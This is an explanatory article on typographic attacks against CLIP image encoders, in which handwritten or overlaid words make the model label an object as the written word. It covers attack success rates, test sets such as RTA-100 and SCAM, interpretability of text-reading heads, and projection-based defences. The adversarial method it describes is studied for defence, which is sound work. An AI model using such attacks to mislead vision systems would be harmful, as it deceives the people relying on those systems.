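# Suppressing text-reading features in CLIP vision encoders to defend against typographic attacks

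## How does CLIP recognise an object, and why can a written word override it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. A CLIP model turns pictures and sentences into vectors of equal length and places a picture's vector near those of the sentences that describe it. Image search, image generators and chatbots that answer questions about pictures all use CLIP or models like it. CLIP models also respond to writing in pictures. If someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may label the apple an iPod. In a typographic attack like this one, a person places a misleading word, called the attack word, in a scene or image, and the model's label matches that word instead of the object.

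Several defences change how the model responds to writing without altering the image. Some correct CLIP's output vector or add a learned token to the class descriptions; others change the weights or switch off the components that carry text. All of them have to remove the word's influence while keeping the object's, and how hard that is depends on how CLIP arrives at a label.

### Two encoders and a shared space

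A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, without anyone sorting the images into classes by hand. They gathered the pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

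The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. A batch of N images and their N captions has N × N possible pairings, but only N are real. For every pairing, the model computes the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training pushes this number up for the N real pairs and down for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The objective does not distinguish between showing a thing and spelling its name, so any property of the picture that helps to single out the right caption lowers the training error, including legible words.

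Once trained, the model can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The model then compares the image embedding **x** with each class embedding **w** and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

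$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{w}_j,\mathbf{x})/\tau)}$$

The model learns the temperature τ during training, and τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the leading class. It started at 0.07, and the training code kept it from falling below 0.01, the value at which similarities are multiplied by 100. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

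A written word can change CLIP's prediction by shifting the similarities only slightly, as this example with invented values illustrates. It uses three candidate classes and τ = 0.01, and compares a bare apple with the same apple with "iPad" written on a paper label.

| Candidate | Bare apple: similarity | Probability | Labelled apple: similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.27 | 99.9% | 0.25 | 4.7% |
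| iPad | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.28 | 95.3% |
| mug | 0.18 | under 0.1% | 0.18 | under 0.1% |

The embedding of the labelled apple is still almost as close to "apple" as before. The label has raised the similarity to "iPad" slightly above that, and the low temperature turns a lead of 0.03 into near certainty. With τ = 0.07, the same similarities would give iPad 53%, apple 34% and mug 13%, so CLIP would still choose iPad, but with less confidence. Because the embedding still represents the apple, a defence only has to lower the similarity to "iPad" by a few hundredths without lowering the similarity to "apple" by as much.

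### Inside the vision transformer

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a vision transformer. Work on defences mostly concerns the transformer, which divides the image into equal squares called patches. For example, ViT-B/32 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and a linear projection of its final state gives the image embedding.

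The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention part and a small network called an MLP. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. To update the class token, each head gives every token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and copies in a mixture of the tokens' contents in those proportions. A head that puts most of its weight on the patches containing letters therefore carries information about those letters into the class token. The MLP then processes each token separately.

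Neither part overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that the token works as a running sum, which engineers call the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the image embedding as a sum of separate contributions. Leaving aside a normalisation step, it is

$$\text{embedding} = P\Big(z^0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}\Big)$$

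where $z^0$ is the class token at the start, $a^{l,h}$ is what head *h* in layer *l* adds to it, $m^l$ is what the MLP of that layer adds, and *P* is the final projection. Researchers still start from this sum: *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it to attach human-readable concepts to individual heads.

Writing the output as a sum lets researchers remove a term and see what changes. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over many images, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1 to 3 points, depending on the model. Replacing the contributions of every attention layer before the last four with their averages also had little effect, but accuracy collapsed when they included those four. They also searched for the text descriptions that best matched the output of each late head. For one head, the best matches were "A photo with the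 letter V" and the same phrase with F, D, T and X, and they labelled it "Letters". These experiments measure only direct contributions. An early layer also changes what later layers receive, so it can matter even if its own term in the sum is small.

### How the attack came to light

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of single units inside CLIP, made the attack public on 4 March 2021. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read and suggested research into attacks with text, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests. Many of the units studied responded to one subject in several forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another, according to OpenAI's website, responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and dollar signs were enough to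 make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

The best-known demonstration was an apple with a handwritten note that read "iPod", as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) gives the word as "iPad", and both versions now circulate.

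*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested how often such attacks work by writing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's top prediction to the attacker's class. The word "trash" succeeded on 95.4% of the images (as waste container) while changing under 8% of the pixels. "Shark" succeeded on 62.2% (as great white shark), "meow" on 46.5% (as Siamese cat) and "$$$" on 36.4%. Evidently, an attack word does not have to name the class it triggers.

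The team had searched for words that worked, so the rates do not describe an average word. They also come from a ResNet model, with a classifier trained on top of CLIP's features rather than zero-shot classification. The weakness does not depend on either choice. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed objects beside handwritten notes and tested whether CLIP models chose the object or the word. Accuracy fell from 97.8% with the words covered to 36.6% with them visible for OpenAI's ResNet-50, and from 99.1% to 40.1% for its vision transformer ViT-L/14.

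### Captions that repeat the picture

Learning to read helps CLIP during training whenever a caption repeats a word visible in the image. Materzyńska and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, noting that shops, packages and road signs display the names of things beside the things themselves. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often captions repeat visible words by running text-recognition software over almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a public web collection used to train OpenCLIP, a family of open reproductions of CLIP. Of these images, 54.6% contained text. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when near matches were included to allow for recognition errors. Among the images with text, about 60% of captions repeated at least one word exactly.

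Two experiments show that CLIP models do use the text in an image when matching it to a caption. In the first, Lin and colleagues painted out the text and recomputed the similarity that OpenAI's CLIP assigns to image and caption. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting out areas at positions taken from other images' text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the loss came from the missing words and not from damage to the picture.

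In the second experiment, they trained new models on selected sets of three million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on a random selection reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 22.8% when trained only on images without text and 7.1% when trained only on images with text. The model trained only on images with text was the best of the three at matching pictured words to their spelling. Whether the captions repeated the text in the images mattered more than whether the images contained text. When every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, accuracy was 19.3%. When every caption consisted entirely of words visible in the image, accuracy was 1.2%, because the model had learned to match words and almost nothing else.

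One weakness in the count is that LAION-2B is not the collection OpenAI used. Its makers kept only image-caption pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28, so a model that already responds to writing helped choose the data. Lin and colleagues therefore checked CC12M, a collection put together without CLIP. They found text in 37% of the images, and about 6% of caption words exactly repeated text in the image. Captions on the web therefore repeat text from images even without CLIP filtering, but the filtering probably increases the repetition. Results from Westerhoff and colleagues are consistent with this. One vision transformer design scored 88.7% on their attacked photographs after training on an unfiltered web pool, and 71.2% after training on a part of the pool chosen by CLIP similarity.

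This suggests training CLIP on images without writing. Lin and colleagues did so with 107 million image-text pairs from LAION. The average similarity between a picture of a word and the same word as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, but ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%. The new model was trained on about a quarter as many pairs, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the missing text. Still, anyone who already relies on a trained CLIP model has good reason to prefer repairing it to training a new one. Whether it can be repaired depends on how separate reading and object recognition are inside the encoder.

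### What the percentages measure

Tests of defences measure three rates. Clean accuracy is the share of images without an attack word that the model labels correctly. Object accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels with the true object. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that it labels with the attack word.

Object accuracy and attack success often don't add up to 100%, because the model can give a third answer. Suppose a model has 100 labels to choose from and sees 100 attacked photographs. It names the object in 55, the attack word in 30, and something else in the remaining 15, perhaps a similar breed of dog that it would have confused with the right one anyway. Now suppose that a defence cuts attack success to 10% but raises object accuracy only to 60%. The attacker gets the desired answer far less often, yet the model is still wrong on 40 photographs, compared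 with 45 before, because third answers have doubled to 30.

Westerhoff and colleagues give the model only two labels to choose from, the object and the attack word, so the rates at which it picks each must sum to 100%. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, let the model choose from the names of all the objects and all the attack words in a test set. Random guessing is right half the time with two labels and about 1% of the time with 100, so the same model can score very differently on the same photographs.

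Azuma and Matsui measured ViT-B/32's average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets. It was 61.6% on clean images and 34.6% after they wrote a wrong class name on every image. The attack accounts for this 27-point drop, while the remaining errors also occurred on clean images.

### The usual test sets

Four collections of real photographs recur in the literature, along with images to which researchers add words by computer.

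| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |
| ImageNet-100 with overlays | varies with the split | 100 | 100 |

Materzyńska and colleagues made the Disentangling set to test their own defence. They report 180 images, though they give 200 in one caption, and Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Both 180 and 171 fit nine photographs per object, so one object was probably dropped. The set has so few attack words that a single word CLIP reads unusually well can shift the result.

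The PAINT set is named after a method of averaging weights. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) put sticky notes with wrong names on objects, such as "desk" on a mug, and allowed any object or word. They score the photographs as a choice between two labels, whereas Azuma and Matsui score them against the full list of labels.

For RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui put handwritten tags on objects and photographed them with an iPhone from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. Each tag shows the name of another object in the set, so a frisbee might be labelled "pen". They chose the lettering style, tag colour and pen colour at random.

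SCAM is the most varied dataset. Nine people photographed objects indoors and outdoors, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn". Westerhoff and colleagues also supply two edited versions of every scene. NoSCAM covers the writing with the colour of the note, which gives each attacked photograph a clean counterpart that the older datasets lack. SynthSCAM puts the text back in a standard font. They also tested multimodal language models.

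ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. Researchers turn it into an attack set by writing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image. Azuma and Matsui, following the PAINT recipe, vary the font, colour and size (20 to 40 points) and keep the whole word visible. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) builds its version, ImageNet-100-typo, on the same principle. These overlays are easy to make, so researchers often use them to build a defence as well as to test it. Success on them may then reflect familiarity with typed text, so results on the photographs are stronger evidence.

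Typed words are still a fair substitute for handwriting. Across 99 CLIP-style models, Westerhoff and colleagues found that handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and typed ones by 36. Among models that did well on the covered notes, the typed word also succeeded in about 95% of the scenes where the handwritten word did, but nearly a third of the successful typed attacks failed when the same word was handwritten.

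## Is reading separate from object recognition inside the encoder?

A defence can remove the written word and keep the object only if the encoder represents them separately somewhere. A picture of the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog might have quite different embeddings, or similar embeddings produced by different parts of the network. Contrastive training pulls both pictures towards captions about dogs, so we should expect some similarity at the output however the encoder works inside. That similarity would rule out few defences, because many act on components earlier in the network.

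### Matching pictures of words

Materzyńska and colleagues measured how similar the image encoder's outputs are for written words and photographs, without using the text encoder. They drew each class name as text on a white background, embedded these pictures with the image encoder, and assigned each photograph to the class whose word picture had the closest embedding. A photograph of a playground counted as correct if its closest match was the picture of the word "playground". They ran the test on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

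| What the photograph is compared with | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class names as text, without prompt wording | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Pictures of the class names | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Random guessing | 0.27% | 0.10% |

The matches are far above chance, so the encoder does link written words with the appearance of the things they name. But the link is weak, since on ImageNet the word pictures gave less than a fifth of the accuracy of ordinary text. Some scenes also include signs that name them. If a bakery has "bakery" over the door, CLIP can match the word picture to the sign without using the bakery's appearance.

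The same team then tested whether CLIP can read only familiar words. They made pictures of 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters, and had CLIP pick the correct spelling for each picture from 20,000 candidates. It was right for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the random strings, a gap of about 15 points. When it had to match spellings to pictures instead, the figures were 91.46% and 79.19%. A string like "vfnpcd" has no meaning and is unlikely to have appeared in CLIP's training data, so the image encoder's output must contain some information about the letters themselves.

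These results show that CLIP can spell without relying on meaning, but they don't identify which components do the spelling. The same components could in principle recognise both letters and objects such as teapots.

### Does the meaning of the word matter?

People take longer to categorise a picture if a word printed over it is close to it in meaning. Psychologists commonly explain this by assuming that words and pictures activate the same representations of meaning, which then compete. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues looked for the same pattern in CLIP (*Language-biased image classification*, 2022). They wrote each of 150 words on each of 274 images and counted how often CLIP's label changed. Some words were broad, such as "animal", and others specific, such as "dog". The labels CLIP could choose from were either all broad or all specific.

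When the written word was among the candidate labels, 92.77% of the assigned labels changed for broad words with broad labels, and 73.97% changed for specific words with specific labels. Labels also changed when the word was not a candidate, 41.24% of the time for broad words with specific labels and 28.29% for specific words with broad labels. Some of the new labels were related to the written word, so the word's meaning, as well as its spelling, has some effect on the label.

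Yet the word's relation to the pictured object made no visible difference to whether the label changed. Lemesle and colleagues measured relatedness with Word2Vec, an older model that represents words as vectors, and found similar values for images whose labels changed and those whose labels did not. They also compared the image embeddings with one another. Without words, pictures of the same broad category formed clusters. Writing the same word on every picture brought all the embeddings closer together but left the clusters in place, and the pattern was much the same for "animal" as for "person". If the written word "animal" shared its representation with pictured animals, it should have affected the animal pictures differently from the rest.

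They concluded that the image encoder represents written words separately from pictured things. That is hard to square with the photographs that matched pictures of their class names, unless the separation is only partial. One way to reconcile the two findings is to suppose that a word adds roughly the same vector to any image:

$$e(\text{image with word}) \approx a\,e(\text{image}) + b\,v_{\text{word}}$$

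Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers. A sum like this would make all the embeddings more alike and largely preserve the clusters, even if the vector for "dog" pointed partly towards photographs of dogs. None of these studies tested this simplified equation directly, but another result from Lemesle and colleagues fits it. When every candidate description named the written word as well as a possible object, the share of changed labels fell from 73.97% to 34.92% for specific words and labels. With the word in every description, the choice depended more on the object, and the embedding evidently still held enough information about the object.

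### When words reach the class token

Hufe and colleagues looked inside the encoder with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For the class token $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\hat{y}_\ell = W h_\ell + b$$

and only *W* and *b* are learned. The team trained two probes per layer on ImageNet-100-typo, one to predict the object and one to predict the attack word. They did this for five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

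The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The attack-word probe was poor in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. This difference would be expected if separate components supplied the two kinds of information. It also suggests that a defence can work without changing the first half of the encoder.

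However, the probes read only the class token. Low accuracy in an early layer means that this token does not yet contain the word in a usable form, but the patch tokens may already contain it. The sudden rise in accuracy could therefore happen when attention heads copy the word to the class token, long after the encoder has begun to process the letters.

Hufe and colleagues also compared accuracy before and after each part of a layer. Attention consistently raised it for both objects and words, while the MLPs tended to lower it. To test whether the MLPs compress the class token, they estimated its intrinsic dimension in ViT-B by counting how many principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), starting with the largest, are needed to cover 95% of the total variance. This number tended to rise after attention and fall after the MLPs, most clearly in layers 3 to 7.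 In layers 9 and 11, however, the MLPs raised it, and the attention part of layer 11 lowered it sharply. These exceptions are in the half of the network where the attack word becomes readable, which is where a defence would most need the compression account to hold.

### What a probe can't settle

High probe accuracy means that a linear classifier can extract the information, but CLIP may not use it. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, since an MLP may keep the information but rearrange it into a form that a linear classifier can't extract. The attack-word probe chooses among only 100 words, so it could succeed by telling 100 visual patterns apart, which is easier than spelling.

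A probe may also learn the wrong feature. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish ordinary ImageNet-100 images from copies with added words. It separated them perfectly, scoring 1.0 where chance is 0.5. But many of the ordinary images already contained writing, and the classifier still grouped them with the text-free ones, so it had learned the look of the added words rather than text in general. A cruder measure, the amount of attention from one head in layer 6 to the image patches, scored only 0.887, but it was probably the better detector of text because it also rose for ordinary images with watermarks and copyright tags.

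In every model, the attack word became readable after layers with heads that attend strongly to text, but the probes alone show only a correlation. Establishing a cause requires changing a component and checking whether the model's answer changes. Hufe and colleagues later did this with attention heads, and the attacks weakened. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that strong attention to text doesn't show what a head passes on, because the head transforms the tokens before copying them and may lose the letters.

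### Heads that respond to letters

The text-based decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues examines what a head passes on. For a given head, their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from the head's contributions $c_k$ to the embeddings of many images, and from a pool of 3,498 descriptions with embeddings $r_j$. It picks the description along which the contributions vary most,

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \ \mathrm{Var}_k\,\langle c_k, r_j\rangle$$

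then removes that direction from all the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. The result is a short list of phrases that together account for much of what the head adds. With 60 phrases per head for the last four layers of ViT-L, and averages in place of everything else, the model kept 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% for the full model.

Besides the "Letters" head in layer 22, several other heads have letters among their top phrases, mixed with unrelated things. One head in layer 23 has the letters N and J along with "A fin" and "Unusual angle". A head in layer 21 has the letter R along with dogs, a bridge and castle walls, and two heads in layer 20 mix a letter with places or city nightlife. Switching off only the "Letters" head would leave these heads active, but switching them off too might remove more than letters.

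The labels depend on the pool of phrases, which Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write. When they noticed letters among the early results, they asked for more phrases about letters. A head that carries whole words or logos could only get the closest phrase in the pool. The researchers acknowledge that many heads have no clear role, perhaps because the pool lacks the right description or because several heads do a job together.

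Still, the labels were good enough to help with a related problem. CLIP often misjudges whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird when the background doesn't match the type of bird. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads they had labelled as carrying location and replaced their direct contributions with averages. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the choice of heads mattered. In the larger ViT-H, the gain was only 6 points.

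*From Weights to Concepts* also supports the idea that heads specialise, and because it analyses only the weights, its findings don't depend on a particular set of test images. In many heads, the main input and output directions belong to one theme, such as colours or locations. This holds across model sizes and training methods. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) gives evidence against specialised heads in CLIP's convolutional models. These models have few attention heads compared with the number of concepts they learn, so each head has to encode several.

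Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on text. They broke each head's output into many small features and checked which images activated each one. Some features responded to images of similar objects, while others responded to images that had little in common except writing, such as product labels, book covers and watermarks. Many heads contained mostly one type of feature, and the division was clearest in the last fifth of the layers. They left the heads in between unassigned, so reading and object recognition are only partly separate in the encoder.

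The text heads may detect something more basic than words. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly their features depended on text at the edge of an image, then repeated the ranking with scrambled letter shapes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14, where 1 means an identical order. The heads evidently respond to the look of script, whether or not it is legible, though they may still pass on information about which word is written. In ViT-B/16, plain borders without text predicted a head's role in the attack almost as well as real words did, so some of its apparent reading heads may respond to anything at the edge. This was not true in ViT-H/14, so the evidence for heads devoted to text is stronger in the larger model.

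### Neurons that respond to both

The multimodal neurons are the best argument that reading and object recognition overlap. If one unit responds both to spiders and to the word "spider", the two share at least that unit. OpenAI described the highest layers of CLIP as organising images by idea, across photographs, drawings and text.

A neuron that responds to both words and objects may not represent a single concept, though. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced the effect of individual neurons through later attention heads to the output and found that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Some overlap between words and objects could therefore arise because the network has more concepts than neurons. Chance is a poor explanation for the spider neuron, whose triggers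 are clearly related. But because other overlaps may be coincidental, a list of such neurons can't measure how entangled reading and object recognition are across the whole encoder.

The neurons that OpenAI described also come from a ResNet, whereas the probes and most of the evidence on heads come from vision transformers. Even if transformers have similar neurons, they could still have separate heads for reading. The encoder can process letters and objects partly separately and combine them near the output, where both have to match the same caption. This is the most plausible account on present evidence, and if it is right, the effect of a defence depends on where it intervenes. Blocking a head that carries information about letters could leave most of the object processing intact, but switching off the neuron that responds to both "$$$" and piggy banks would probably make real piggy banks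 harder to recognise.

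## Can a projection remove the written word from the embedding?

The image embedding is the last point where a defence can act before CLIP compares an image with the class descriptions. By then the encoder has merged the written word and the object into one vector, which has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32. If writing and objects occupy different directions in the shared embedding space, an orthogonal projection can delete the writing directions, removing the word and leaving the object. This doesn't require knowing which heads or neurons process the text.

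### Dropping a direction

In an invented example, embeddings have three coordinates. The first represents looking like an apple, the second looking like a tablet computer, and the third containing the letters of "iPad". The description "apple" has the embedding (1, 0, 0). The description "iPad" has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), because captions with that word accompany both pictures of the device and pictures of its name. An image of an apple with "iPad" written on a label has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8).

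| Coordinates used | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPad" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | 0.64 | iPad |
| Only the first two | 1.00 | 0.00 | apple |

Without the third coordinate, the image becomes (0.6, 0) and "iPad" becomes (0, 0.6), which are perpendicular. A real iPad with no writing on it, (0, 1, 0), is still classified as "iPad", and its similarity to that label rises from 0.6 to 1.

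The projection works here because the written word affects only the third coordinate. But CLIP links written words with the appearance of the things they name, so the word could raise the second coordinate too. If it raised it to 0.7, the projected image would be (0.6, 0.7), with a similarity of 0.65 to "apple" and 0.76 to "iPad", and the attack would still work. Deleting the second coordinate as well would stop the attack, but CLIP could no longer recognise real iPads.

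For CLIP, the projection is a matrix *W* with *k* rows and 512 columns, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. It applies to images and class descriptions alike, so the similarity between an image **x** and a description **w** becomes

$$\cos(W\mathbf{x},\, W\mathbf{w})$$

The projection removes any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to all *k* rows of *W*. With 512 rows, *W* only rotates the space, so it removes nothing and every similarity stays the same. A projection can therefore change CLIP's predictions only if it has fewer than 512 rows.

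### Learning which directions to keep

Materzyńska and colleagues learned *W* from examples, using embeddings that they computed once with an unchanged CLIP model. Each example had five parts. For a photograph of a dog and the word "teapot", they would be:

- the photograph of the dog, $x_i$
- the description "an image of a dog", $y_i$
- a picture of the word "teapot" on a white background, $x_t$
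- the word "teapot" as ordinary text, $y_t$
- the photograph of the dog with "teapot" printed on it, $x_{it}$

The photographs came from ImageNet and the words from a list of 182,329 English words. Half of the examples used random letter strings instead, which should keep *W* from relying on familiar words.

Six pairs of these parts each have a contrastive loss *L*, of the kind that trained CLIP but calculated after projection. Three of the losses concern the object and three concern the word:

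$$L_{\text{object}} = L(x_i,y_i) + L(x_{it},y_i) + L(x_{it},x_i)$$

$$L_{\text{word}} = L(x_t,y_t) + L(x_{it},x_t) + L(x_{it},y_t)$$

The team trained two projections with opposite aims, "forget to spell" and "learn to spell", by minimising

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{word}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

$$L_{\text{spell}} = L_{\text{word}} - L_{\text{object}} + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

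Minimising the "forget" objective pulls the dog labelled "teapot" towards the plain photograph and towards "an image of a dog", and pushes it away from "teapot" in both forms. The last term, with weight γ = 0.5, is a penalty that is zero when the rows of *W* are perpendicular and have length 1.

Materzyńska and colleagues chose the number of rows for "learn to spell" by trying sizes from 32 to 512 in steps of 32. Matching pictures of random strings to their spelling worked best with 64 rows, and they concluded that 64 dimensions can encode the ability to read. The finished projection, which keeps an eighth of the original dimensions, matched 88.15% of random strings, compared with 61.88% for plain CLIP, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 0.19%. Part of the embedding space can evidently hold the information CLIP uses to read and almost none of the information it uses to recognise objects.

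Removing writing from the embedding is harder than isolating it. The "forget to spell" projection worked best with 256 rows, which discards half of the space. If writing occupied only 64 dimensions, a projection could delete those and keep the other 448. The better result with 256 rows suggests that traces of writing extend beyond 64 dimensions, although training may have failed to find the best directions at larger sizes.

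### Gains and losses

On the team's own 180 photographs, "forget to spell" raised object accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. The team trained the projection only on computer-drawn text, so it did not need examples of writing in real scenes. But the photographs contain just eight attack words, and the results on ImageNet are much less favourable. The table shows how the results depend on the training terms. Reading accuracy is the share of pictured English words that the model matched to the right spelling.

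| Training of the "forget" projection | Clean accuracy | Object accuracy with a printed word | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 56.72% | 33.04% | 76.27% |
| Only the match between attacked and plain photograph | 41.30% | 34.01% | 2.11% |
| All three object terms | 51.52% | 41.39% | 8.47% |
| Three object terms and one word term (final version) | 50.37% | 40.62% | 1.39% |
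| All six terms | 49.60% | 40.05% | 0.07% |
| Final version without the penalty | 12.89% | 9.40% | 0.01% |

Training only on the match between attacked and plain photographs made *W* very insensitive to writing. The model picked out the plain version of an attacked photograph 99% of the time, compared with 90% for unmodified CLIP. But clean accuracy fell by 15 points, because two photographs' embeddings can still match each other when they no longer match the class descriptions. Adding the terms that involve those descriptions recovered about 10 of the 15 points. The object terms alone removed most of the ability to read. The only word term in the final version removed more of it but lowered object accuracy by about a point.

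Without the penalty, the projection ruined object recognition. A matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of length 1 preserves lengths and angles within the directions it keeps. An unconstrained matrix can stretch some directions and flatten others, distorting the similarities that CLIP learned. This distortion probably caused the collapse, which fits the team's explanation that the unconstrained version fails to preserve CLIP's representations.

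The final version gains 7.6 points on ImageNet images with a printed word and loses 6.4 points on those without one. If a share *p* of all images carries an attack word, average accuracy improves only when

$$7.58\,p > 6.35\,(1-p)$$

which requires *p* to exceed 46%. With a gain as large as on the 180 photographs, 19% would be enough. Attacks are presumably much rarer than that in most uses of CLIP, so the projection makes sense mainly where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

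The loss of accuracy can also be larger outside ImageNet. When Azuma and Matsui applied the published projection to ten ordinary datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 61.55% to 49.50%, though object accuracy on attacked photographs rose by 17 points. Clean accuracy fell by about 8 points on ImageNet but by 18 on a dataset of car models. Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projection on ImageNet's classes, so it probably discarded details that those classes don't require, such as the differences between similar cars.

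Another test used an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its CLIP embedding is close to that of a prompt. With plain CLIP, these pictures often contain the prompt as written text. Materzyńska and colleagues generated pictures for 2,000 real and random words and checked them with text-recognition software. The software found the prompt's letters 25 points more often with "learn to spell" than with plain CLIP, and 55 points more often with "learn to spell" than with "forget to spell". The "forget to spell" projection removed most of the spelling, but its pictures still contained shapes that resembled writing, though rarely in the Latin alphabet.

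### Weakening directions instead of deleting them

A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, describe a gentler alternative, a learned matrix that makes some directions count for more and others for less. Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^{T}$, in which the columns $v_j$ of *V* are perpendicular directions and the diagonal entries $\sigma_j$ of Σ are the factors by which *W* stretches them. The score for an image and a description then becomes

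$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \sigma_j^{2}\,(v_j\cdot\mathbf{x})(v_j\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

A direction with σ below 1 contributes less to this sum than it did in plain CLIP.

The matrix learns from preferences, a technique that developers use to train chatbots. For each attacked image *x*, the description of the true object, $y_w$, is the preferred answer and that of the attack word, $y_l$, the rejected one. Training raises the quantity

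$$h = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{CLIP}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

which measures how far the new model has moved towards the object compared with plain CLIP. Take an apple labelled "iPad", with similarities of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.28 to "iPad". At a temperature of 0.01, the second logarithm is −3. If the new matrix turned the deficit of 0.03 into a lead of 0.02, the first logarithm would be 2 and *h* would be 5. A separate term penalises changes to the model's predictions on clean images, which helps to keep the factors σ close to 1.

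After training, the user can adjust the effect by raising every σ to a power *t*. At *t* = 0 the model behaves like plain CLIP, and at *t* = 1 like the trained version. A direction with σ = 0.8 has a weight of 0.64 in the sum at *t* = 1 and only 0.17 at *t* = 4. At *t* = −4 its weight is about 6, so if the direction carries writing, writing affects the model more than it does in plain CLIP.

Afzali and colleagues varied *t* from −4 to 4 and found that the model moved from naming the attack word to naming the object, without further training. They infer that reading and object recognition are linearly separable in the embedding, but this test cannot establish that. The model gives one answer per image, so naming the object often means no longer naming the word, whether or not the two abilities are cleanly separable. Clean accuracy across the whole range of *t* would be better evidence, since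 any overlap should cause errors in object recognition.

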